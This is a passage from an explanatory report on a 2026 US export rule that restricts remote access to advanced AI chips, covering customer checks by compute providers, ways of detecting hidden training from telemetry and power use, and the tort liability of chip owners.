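The core of the rule is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, when the person doing so has knowledge that they are destined for a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The aggregate is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about twenty others.

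National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or four racks of its GB300 system. At their top speed for 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s could complete a training run the size of PaLM's in about 40 days, but a run large enough to fall under SB 1047 would take them more than four years. The threshold is therefore well below what a company needs to train a frontier model, though 758 H100s could serve an existing model to a great many users.

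The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. The old limit applied to shipments and the new one applies to access, so the two are not quite comparable. An owner can have 50,000 H100s and need no licence under section 744.24 as long as restricted companies use few enough of them.

It is less clear whether an owner must add all its restricted customers together. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, which suggests that ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead refers to supplying "a" restricted company and advises owners to keep count by customer group. Using the combined figure is safer.

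Chips in separate buildings count together toward the threshold if the buildings are "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. But a Chinese company could probably rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without taking any of them over the threshold. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run many copies of a finished one.

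Renting through a middleman does not avoid the rule either, because it applies to access "to or for" a restricted company. In the preamble, which explains the legal provisions, BIS gives the example of a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a company in a restricted country, helps to train them or provides models to it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this requires more checks on customers. Knowing that a tenant is a Japanese software firm is no longer enough if the firm's main client is in Shenzhen.

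### The owner's duties before and after delivery

The duty to check customers applies to most owners indirectly, through their suppliers. To show that it lacks knowledge, a seller must obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks and be able to produce it. This must include whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller is presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves the problem before shipping. An owner that will not tell Nvidia or a server builder about its customers should therefore not expect to receive chips.

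This goes beyond BIS's ordinary guidance, which lets a seller accept a customer's statements unless something looks wrong. Here, missing information is itself a red flag. Minority shareholders also create a difficulty, because the licence requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but the checks must cover ownership and control more widely. Holland & Knight thinks the rule may define "parent" broadly. A hardware owner whose tenant is 30 percent Chinese-owned would have to record this and judge whether the investor controls the tenant.

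The rule still applies after the chips are installed. If a data centre later starts supplying more than the threshold to restricted companies, BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, and the owner, operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then get a licence. WilmerHale notes that this binds anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and that data centres run by American companies are not exempt. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty in writing.

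BIS decides licence applications case by case, and companies cannot use the EAR's usual licence exceptions. BIS may also notify a particular company that it needs a licence for certain goods or customers. The rule covers foreign-made servers that contain controlled US chips. A foreign product with only a small share of US parts is normally exempt from the EAR, but the exemption does not apply to anyone who knows of the prohibited use.

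An owner therefore has good reason to keep checking its tenants throughout the rental. Katten recommends that owners identify the people who ultimately own each customer, obtain statements about intended uses such as model training, and forbid resale to restricted companies. It also advises owners to secure contractual rights to audit, suspend and terminate a customer, and to keep a running count of the computing allocated to each group across linked sites. The rule does not require these steps, but without them an owner might not notice that it had crossed the threshold.

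### An older rule with a lower threshold

An owner below 12 million TPP may still need a licence under an older provision, section 744.23, which is the source of the 2023 words "for an entity". In the new preamble, BIS asserts that these words have always covered both purchases by restricted companies and data centres where a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it uses more than half of the computing. A Thai company that rents 120 of its 200 H100s to a Chinese laboratory is far below the new 12 million TPP threshold but above the one-half threshold.

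BIS says that companies in violation should report themselves. On BIS's reading, some owners who relied on the earlier advice on computing services have been breaking the law since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". Katten encourages owners to speak to a lawyer before they disclose anything, which seems sensible because they might be admitting to a violation that a court would not recognise.

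### Existing customers and recommender systems

A data centre that was already supplying significant computing to restricted companies before BIS published the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, if it wants to continue. An application still pending on that date would not be enough.

It is unclear what happens to an owner that misses the date. BIS warns that it would "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off its chip supply than a penalty for breaking the law. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the existing prohibition that such a licence would lift, or define "significant", although BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold. An owner that takes on a new restricted customer is in a worse position, because BIS would treat that as an unlicensed transfer.

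The rule exempts computing that a restricted company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content to users. Online shops and social media companies use these systems, and BIS considers them a lesser threat to national security. A system that generates new text, images, sound, video or software does not qualify. If a shop used the same system to recommend shoes and to write descriptions of them, it would lose the exemption. The supplier must also send BIS a report that identifies the customer, the amount of computing and the checks performed.

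The preamble appears to contradict this exemption. Katten points to a passage in which BIS lets operators continue serving recommender systems for 90 days but then expects them to have a licence. In its summary of the rule, however, BIS says without qualification that the licence requirement will not apply to such systems. The regulation should normally outweigh the preamble, but an owner with a large Chinese shopping site as a tenant would be rash to rely on that without asking BIS.

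### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. It will consider how good each country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS. An owner in Singapore will therefore usually need a licence to sell its old servers to another Singaporean company.

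This licence is not required if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead report each month on the parties and their parents, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a local competitor could not. Both would still need a licence under section 744.24 to supply restricted companies above the threshold. Holland & Knight says advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved.

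BIS also puts pressure on governments. It is considering import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, so an owner could suffer because its government was lax, even if it had checked its own customers carefully. BIS may also place foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, a register of organisations that Americans may not freely supply.

### Example: a Malaysian tenant gets a Chinese parent

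Suppose a Malaysian company owns and operates a data centre with 1,500 H100s. A software firm in Kuala Lumpur rents 1,000 of them, and companies from Malaysia and Japan use the rest. In January 2027 a company based in Shenzhen agrees to buy the software firm, and the sale will close on 1 March. The software firm's staff, address and work will stay the same.

On 1 March the tenant will become a restricted company, because its ultimate parent will then be headquartered in China. The tenant's 1,000 H100s total about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. BIS would treat the change as an in-country transfer, and the data-centre owner would need a licence by the time the sale closed. The 90 days allowed for existing arrangements would not apply, because the owner was not supplying a restricted company before the rule was published.

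The owner should apply for a licence as soon as it hears of the sale. If it has no licence by 1 March, it has to suspend the tenant or reduce the tenant's share. Cutting the tenant to 757 H100s would bring it just below 12 million TPP, but that is slightly more than half of the data centre, so the older provision could still apply. With 750, the tenant would have exactly half and be below both limits, provided the owner had no other restricted customers. Because the chips are in Malaysia, the owner should also ask BIS whether the requirement for transfers within the country applies to the change.

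| Situation | What the owner must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| The Shenzhen company bought the tenant before 19 November 2026 | Obtain a licence to continue | 17 February 2027 |
| The sale closes on 1 March 2027 | Obtain a licence, or suspend or reduce the tenant | 1 March 2027 |
| The tenant runs only a recommender system | Make sure the supplier reports to BIS, and ask BIS whether a licence is needed | Before relying on the exemption |
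| A Japanese company buys the tenant instead | Check that the tenant does not train or provide models for restricted companies | Before the sale closes, and from then on |

If the owner found out about the sale only in April, its liability would depend on why it had not known sooner. A firm whose tenant had lied when asked to report changes of ownership could argue that it had no knowledge of the sale. A firm that had ignored newspaper reports of the takeover would have a much weaker case. A maintenance company that kept servicing the machines after learning of an unlicensed transfer could also violate General Prohibition 10.

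### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The rule rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports every part of the rule, because BIS now appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, as well as the movement of goods. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Its argument is strongest when an owner changes how the chips are used, since a change of use already counts as a transfer. A licence requirement is harder to defend for a Malaysian company whose chips have not moved and whose activities have not changed since before the rule.

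Congress has considered a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would remove much of this doubt. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items over the internet. The House of Representatives passed it, and BIS had argued for it, apparently because the agency believed it needed a change in the statute. That history could help an owner who challenged the rule in court.

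The bill had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and the bill will lapse if the old Congress has not passed it by then. The Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of exported chips, is a separate bill.

### Reactions abroad and in industry

On 17 November, days before President Xi Jinping was due to host President Trump in Shenzhen, China's commerce ministry objected to the US restrictions. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The ministry threatened countermeasures without describing them. *China warns US of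 retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, in The Straits Times, notes that a trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in January. Owners with many Chinese customers therefore face uncertainty from both governments.

Malaysia's trade minister said in the week before the rule appeared that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each figure could help check the other. If a company had imported 10,000 H100s, the chips alone would draw up to 7 megawatts, and much lower power use would suggest that they were idle or had gone elsewhere. The figures would not show who was using the chips, which is what matters under section 744.24.

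Law firms advising the industry mostly complain about cost and vagueness. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden for everyone from chip designers to cloud companies. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comments to BIS. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and expects it to affect more companies than the Diffusion Rule's allowance would have. Katten is a little more reassuring. It notes that data centres in Europe can keep buying US chips for ordinary customers, but warns that a large dedicated cluster or an opaque reseller could trigger the licence requirement even there.

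### Who the rule leaves out

Whether Section 744.24 applies depends on where a customer comes from and how much computing it gets, and hardly at all on what it uses the computing for. A criminal group with a company in Portugal could rent 5,000 H100s in Norway to develop malicious software, and this section would not require anyone to apply for a licence or report it. A Chinese hospital that rented 800 H100s in Norway to study cancer would need a licence. Other parts of the EAR forbid support for uses such as weapons of mass destruction, whatever the customer's nationality, but they generally apply only if the owner knows about the use.

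The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, and that an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. Section 744.24 therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting 5,000 H100s in Virginia, although a provider in Norway would need a licence to rent it the same chips. The proposed US identity rule of 2024 would have partly closed this gap. According to Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer*, the proposed rule would also have applied to cloud companies' foreign resellers and let the Commerce Department bar certain foreign customers.

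The main laws elsewhere focus more on the security of an owner's systems than on what customers use them for. The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents, which should help against intruders. The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems, so it largely doesn't cover a company that only rents out chips. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 impose security and reporting duties on larger cloud companies. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of many online services to verify users' real identities and stop them spreading prohibited information. None of these laws has an equivalent of section 744.24.

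American law can nevertheless require a Chinese owner to check its customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, provides for case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China, rather than a presumption of refusal. The exporter must certify that the Chinese recipient will screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access, and must describe the site's physical security. It must also list remote users in, or with parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A data centre in Shanghai that buys H200s lawfully takes on security measures and customer checks that the November rule doesn't require of any American data centre.

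## What can an owner find out about a customer and a workload?

To comply with the November rule, a compute provider has to know who its customers are, who owns them and how much computing each one gets. To prevent misuse more generally, it would also need some idea of what customers do with the chips. Providers can measure the amount of computing accurately and establish who their customers are fairly well. They know much less about what the computing is for, mainly because they promise not to read their customers' code and data.

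*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for providers in regulating frontier AI. As securers, they protect buildings, machines and networks against thieves and intruders. As record keepers, they store information about who used which chips and for how long. As verifiers, they check that customers are who they claim to be and that the work matches its description. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. Governments already use other businesses in this way. Airlines, for example, have to check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding.

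Record keeping is the easiest role, because providers already do it for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. They need not send their records to anyone until an authority has legal grounds to ask. Heim and colleagues think ordinary data-centre security is good enough against opportunists but almost certainly not against hackers who work for a government. The provider secures the building, the firmware and the network, but the customer is responsible for its own passwords and staff, so an intruder can get in through a careless customer even if the provider has done its part.

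A provider can easily close an account, but it can refuse to run a particular model only if it knows which model the customer is running. It normally cannot find that out without looking at the customer's code or data.

### Checking the customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require KYC checks on anyone who uses more than a set amount of computing. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Billing records would show when a customer was approaching the threshold, so the provider could do the checks in time. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly as algorithms improved.

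The provider would collect the company's registration documents, its address and the names of its directors. It would also identify the company's beneficial owners, which Egan and Heim define, following the US Treasury, as anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider would compare all this with government registers, ask what the computing was for and who else would use it, and watch for later changes. It would report customers who fitted a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include being on a sanctions list, logging in from a country of concern, or requesting far more computing than developers normally use for leading models.

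Suppose a company that registered in Dubai six months ago asks to rent 2,000 H100s for three months, saying it will train a model to translate legal documents. It has one director and no published accounts. The provider could confirm that the company exists, but it would also want to know who was paying. If the money came from a fund that would not name its investors, the provider would report the customer, and the customer might have to explain its funding or lose access.

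A careful adversary can plan for such checks. If five investors each own 20 percent of a company, all are below the 25 percent line, and the provider would have to identify one of them only if that person also had substantial control, which is harder to establish from documents than ownership. Heim and colleagues add that websites already claim to use AI to make convincing photographs of fake identity cards. They suggest that providers could commission intelligence reports on their riskiest customers, as banks sometimes do. That would be practical for a few dozen companies but not for thousands.

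The checks also affect privacy, because the provider would hold the home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers of the people who own its customers. Heim and colleagues reply that data protection law mainly protects individuals, whereas their scheme would apply to a small number of large companies. This reply is good for the companies but weaker for their owners, who are individuals.

Foreign customers may worry more about the provider's government than about the provider. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. Heim and colleagues suggest that, among allies, a provider could report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the US government.

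### How good are the checks?

Avellar and Grunewald rate four checks that a seller or provider could use to learn more about its customers. They focused mainly on chip exporters, but expected cloud companies might need similar methods if export rules came to cover remote access, which the rules now do.

| Check | What it involves | Maturity | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC checks | Tracing owners and executives, and screening them against US government lists | Established | Medium | Ownership data may be incomplete or out of date |
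| KYC audits | Having an accredited auditor confirm that the company did its checks properly | Relatively established | Medium | Companies may fail to report the customers who need checking |
| Line-of-business checks | Comparing the declared use with company filings and accounts | Relatively established | Low | A front company can have a plausible business |
| Audits of computing supplied | Adding up each customer's use from logs and bills | Novel | Medium | Customers can divide their work among providers |

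The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement and do not come from tests. For effectiveness, they considered three kinds of adversary: well-funded organisations linked to a state, businesses that hide behind shell companies, and brokers set up to supply forbidden destinations. "Medium" means that a check gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated adversary could get round it. "Low" means that an adversary with moderate resources could defeat the check if it were used alone. None of the four checks was rated "high". An "established" check is already in use for export controls or in another verification system.

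Line-of-business checks would work best on a customer whose request doesn't fit its business, such as a small biology laboratory that suddenly needs an enormous amount of computing. They would do little against an adversary that bought a real AI start-up, because it wouldn't look unusual for such a company to rent thousands of chips.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit KYC auditors, which it does not do now. Software would compare the auditors' reports with export licences and shipment records to find buyers whom nobody had checked. This should work reasonably well for sales, because exporters already file shipment details with the government. It would work less well for rentals, because a customer who rents chips by the hour leaves no shipment record.

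An audit of computing supplied is more intrusive, because the auditor sees how much each customer uses. The calculation itself is simple:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds in use

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches. A provider that does not know a customer's utilisation can assume 100 percent to get an upper limit on the computation performed. A customer who rents 100 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what Google used to train PaLM, so the provider can rule out a training run of PaLM's size from the bill alone. With 1,000 H100s, the upper limit is ten times higher, just enough to train PaLM. But at 34 percent utilisation, a figure from one of Heim and colleagues' examples, the customer would perform only about 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP. To tell whether such a customer had used as much computation as PaLM's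 training, the provider would need to measure utilisation.

### What banks' experience suggests

KYC comes from banking. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act and later amendments, banks must identify customers and their beneficial owners, look more closely at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim take these duties as their model and also describe what went wrong with them.

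From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce bank reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Some split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 daily reporting threshold, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Others used shell companies to hide their identities. The Treasury responded with a rule requiring companies to name the people who controlled them, starting in January 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States. A compute provider therefore has no complete federal register showing who controls American shell companies.

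Banks' checks on customers are also expensive. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on them in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. It is much harder to measure how much crime they catch. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze only about 0.2 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure leaves out criminals whom the checks deterred, but it is a poor return on the spending if the checks are meant to stop criminal money.

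Compute providers have some advantages over banks. There are far fewer of them, and Egan and Heim expected only a handful of customers to reach their threshold, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly. The November rule weakens this argument, because its threshold is only 758 H100s and chip suppliers must ask about the ownership of a data centre's customers generally. Banks also have common standards, set by an intergovernmental body called the Financial Action Task Force, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information about suspicious money. Compute providers have no comparable system.

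A bank can also see more of the activity it is supposed to police than a compute provider can. Money laundering consists of moving money, and the bank sees the amount, the sender and the recipient. A compute provider sees that a customer used 500 chips for a week, which is consistent with developing either a drug or a computer virus.

### What the provider can see of the work

Without reading the customer's code or data, a provider knows how many chips a customer has, how they are connected and how long they run. It can usually measure the electricity the chips use and the traffic between servers, and some providers also record how busy each chip is. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect such information to improve their services.

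The facts that matter most for KYC are the easiest to fake. A customer can give a false name, use someone else's credit card or disguise its internet address. But the customer can hardly alter the provider's record of how many chips it had and for how long. It can change its power use and network traffic only by changing the computation, which usually slows the work down.

These measurements can help identify the type of work. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A service that answers requests from the public has much more internet traffic. Heim and colleagues propose that providers ask large customers what they intend to do, compare the answer with these measurements and follow up if the two don't match.

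Customers may still fear for their trade secrets, especially if the provider is also a competitor. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only the chip-hours and the way the chips are connected, which customers have to specify in their orders anyway. The scheme therefore requires no new information about customers' work, although it lets the provider use existing information for a new purpose.

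### Can the measurements reveal training?

Researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on more than 3,000 jobs from a computing centre at MIT. According to Heim and colleagues, it distinguished AI jobs with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Such studies used only a few hardware set-ups, and the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so real customers' work is probably more varied. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested these methods against customers who deliberately disguised their work.

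Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips can report every second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, to detect training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, covering training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

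Training is recognisable partly because it takes more computing than inference. Training on a piece of text involves processing it and then calculating how to adjust the model's parameters, and the second step takes about twice as much computing as the first. Rahman and Tajdari therefore estimate that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. A customer can spread that energy use over a longer period or hide it among other work, but cannot avoid it.

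Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. Some disguises slowed the chips down, some mixed training with inference, and some imitated cryptocurrency mining. The classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. The researchers also tested it on unfamiliar disguises by leaving each family out of its training in turn. It detected an average of 95.2 percent of the disguised work, excluding attacks by people who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Against those attackers, it detected only 43 to 87 percent.

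When training was spread across several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of the disguised work, because traffic between the chips gave it more clues. This is encouraging, since dangerous training usually takes many chips. But the largest tests used eight chips, and results may differ on a cluster of 10,000.

False alarms are a serious problem for any provider that uses such a classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly identified about 3 percent of other work as training. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which ten are training runs that customers have described as something else. The classifier would probably flag all ten, but it would also wrongly flag about 300 other jobs. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if the provider had to report each case to a regulator.

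The provider can reduce false alarms by checking only customers with enough chips to matter. If 200 of the 10,000 jobs were that large, including all ten hidden training runs, there would be about six false alarms, and staff could ask the flagged customers for an explanation. The provider could also set the classifier to flag fewer jobs, but it would then miss more hidden runs. A regulator might accept many false alarms to catch every hidden run, while a provider that wants to keep its customers would probably rather miss some runs than flag innocent customers.

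### Checking the owner's own account

These measurements come from the chips, so they are useful only if whoever controls the machine has not tampered with them. A tenant normally cannot change them, but an owner could send a regulator invented or old figures. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method would work against a dishonest owner only if the chips had tamper-resistant counters and signed their reports. A regulator could avoid relying on the owner by measuring electricity from outside.

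Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other activity with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training was recognizable mainly because the chip's power draw dips briefly while it updates the model's weights.

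They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. Tested on each disguise after learning from the others, the classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training hidden by three of them. It caught the fourth, which slipped small updates to part of a model into a stream of inference, 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised that rate to at least 98 percent. These results come from a single chip. The method needs physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site, so it would be expensive to use on thousands of chips.

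A probe this sensitive could also expose secrets to industrial spies. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. But the classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, so a regulator could use a slower probe, which should reveal less.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) consider a single electricity meter for a whole site rather than a probe on every chip. The chips in a large training run work in step. About once a second they all calculate, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. This makes the site's electricity use rise and fall in a rhythm. The rhythm speeds up and slows down, so Kimpson and colleagues track it with a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

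With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight disguises. Most failed, but varying the work in each step by extreme amounts could hide training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method caught 87 percent of runs that used this disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. In a small experiment with a real model, training with this disguise took 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

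All the detection rates come from simulated electricity data, so nobody yet knows how well the method works at a real data centre. An owner might hide the rhythm by installing batteries that charge and discharge in time with it. Other work with a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of requests, could set off a false alarm. The method would be most useful at a site whose owner says no large-scale training happens there. At an ordinary cloud data centre, where many customers train models lawfully, it would detect training all the time without showing whose it was.

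### What encrypted computing hides

Some providers offer confidential computing, which uses a protected area inside a processor to keep a customer's code and data secret even from the provider. Nvidia's H100 supports this. Providers already promise not to look at customers' data except in limited circumstances, so confidential computing mainly enforces that promise by technical means. It also means that a provider cannot hand over readable customer data, even under a court order.

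Confidential computing hides the model, the training data and the users' requests, but the provider can still see how many chips the customer rents, how long it uses them and how much electricity they consume. From these, the provider can calculate an upper limit on the FLOP used and watch for the patterns of a large training run.

Heim and colleagues see confidential computing partly as an opportunity, because a customer could use it to prove one fact to the provider or a regulator while keeping everything else secret. For example, the customer could prove that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities or had not trained it on a certain dataset. This would be a much better compromise than letting officials inspect the code. But when they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use, and a criminal would have little reason to volunteer one.

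### Customers who spread their work

A customer can stay below a computing threshold by splitting its work among several providers, so that none of them sees the whole job. Heim and colleagues argue that this is difficult if the threshold is slightly above what the most advanced existing models used. Each new generation needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough spare capacity and get the chips to work together across all of them.

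That reply has become weaker as developers have learned to train models with less communication between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, whose developers trained it over the internet and synchronised the sites only once every 38 minutes. A provider might notice which outside addresses its customer's machines contacted and how much data they exchanged, but the customer could hide the pattern by synchronising less often. The reply also depends on a high threshold, because a customer trying to stay below a lower one, such as 758 H100s at each provider, has far more providers to choose from.

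If providers shared information, they could spot one customer renting from several of them. Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform for this, similar to those that banks use to detect fraud. Customers might reasonably object to their provider telling its competitors about their business. Egan and Heim note that antitrust law may also restrict such exchanges, and they want the US government to publish guidance on what is allowed. Providers should share how fast each customer is computing as well as how much it has computed in total, because a developer could train a model partly with one provider and then move to the next before reaching any limit.

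*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests looking for the spending instead. Under the restrictions in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost roughly $441 million, and reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would cost several billion. Spending of that size involves suppliers, buildings and staff, and investigators could look for it as they look for structured bank deposits. This is convincing for a project costing hundreds of millions, but a smaller one would be much easier to hide.

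### Misuse that needs little computing

None of these methods helps much when the misuse needs little computing. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models that need little computing already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and Avellar and Grunewald make the same point about weapons of mass destruction in general. Someone who uses a finished model to write fraudulent messages does no training, and the chips would behave in much the same way if the messages were legitimate.

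Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because the provider still could not tell fraudsters from legitimate customers without reading the text. It would also cover many more innocent customers, producing more false alarms. Egan and Heim would leave such cases to other safeguards, such as intelligence work and cooperation between companies and governments against cyberattacks.

The provider's records might still help after the event. If the police traced a fraud to a particular server, the provider could tell them which account had used it and from which internet addresses. But a customer far below the threshold would not have gone through the full checks. The provider might have only a name, an email address and a credit card number, all of which the customer could have stolen or made up.

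## When is an owner responsible for what someone else did with the chips?

Victims of misuse may sue the owner of the chips if they cannot find the culprit or the culprit has no money. Courts have had few chances to apply tort law to AI chips, so the best guide is how they have treated owners of houses, guns, cars and explosives. Many of the relevant cases are American, and each US state has its own tort law, so the result can depend on where the harm happened.

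### When people must answer for others

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused harm by breaking it. When the harm was a third party's crime, the suit usually fails because people generally have no duty to protect others from a third party, even one they know to be dangerous. In *Wilson v. Gurney* (2026), a party guest helped to throw out an intruder, who then shot him. The Maine Supreme Judicial Court ruled that neither the eighteen-year-old host nor her mother, who owned the house, had a duty to protect the guest.

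Courts make an exception if the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the culprit. Innkeepers, for example, must protect their guests, and parents have some duty to control their children. Open Casebook's *Duty to Control Others* presents *Tarasoff* as the leading case. In that 1976 case, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person. Landlords may also have a duty to protect tenants from foreseeable crime. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew of earlier crimes in the building and had let its security lapse.

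A compute provider might owe its customers a similar duty, but most victims of misuse are strangers to it. Their best argument is that the provider had power over the culprit. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, has a rule for owners who let other people use their property. The Kansas Court of Appeals explained in *Estate of Beckner v. Jensen* (2001) that, under this rule, an owner who is present must take reasonable care to control the user if the owner can do so and should know that it is necessary. A cloud company can stop a customer's job at once, and a judge might accept that staff watching from a control room are "present".

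The Kansas court read the rule narrowly and cleared parents who had let their son hold an overnight party. One guest slept only about an hour and killed a cyclist while driving home. The guest had left their property and was driving his own van, so the parents had no duty to control him. By the same reasoning, an owner who has sold its chips has no duty to control the buyer.

People can also owe a duty if they helped to create the danger, but the Maine court limited this duty to defendants who brought the victim and the culprit together and had reason to know that the culprit was especially likely to commit such a crime. The same court had earlier cleared a summer camp that circulated a contact list before a former counsellor assaulted a former camper, because the camp knew too little about the counsellor to foresee the assault.

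Handing a dangerous thing to someone known to be unfit to use it is called negligent entrustment. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals (2019), the victim must prove that:

- the recipient was incompetent because of youth, inexperience, habitual recklessness or something similar
- the supplier knew this or had reason to know it
- the supplier handed over the thing
- the supplier's negligence and the recipient's conduct together caused the injury

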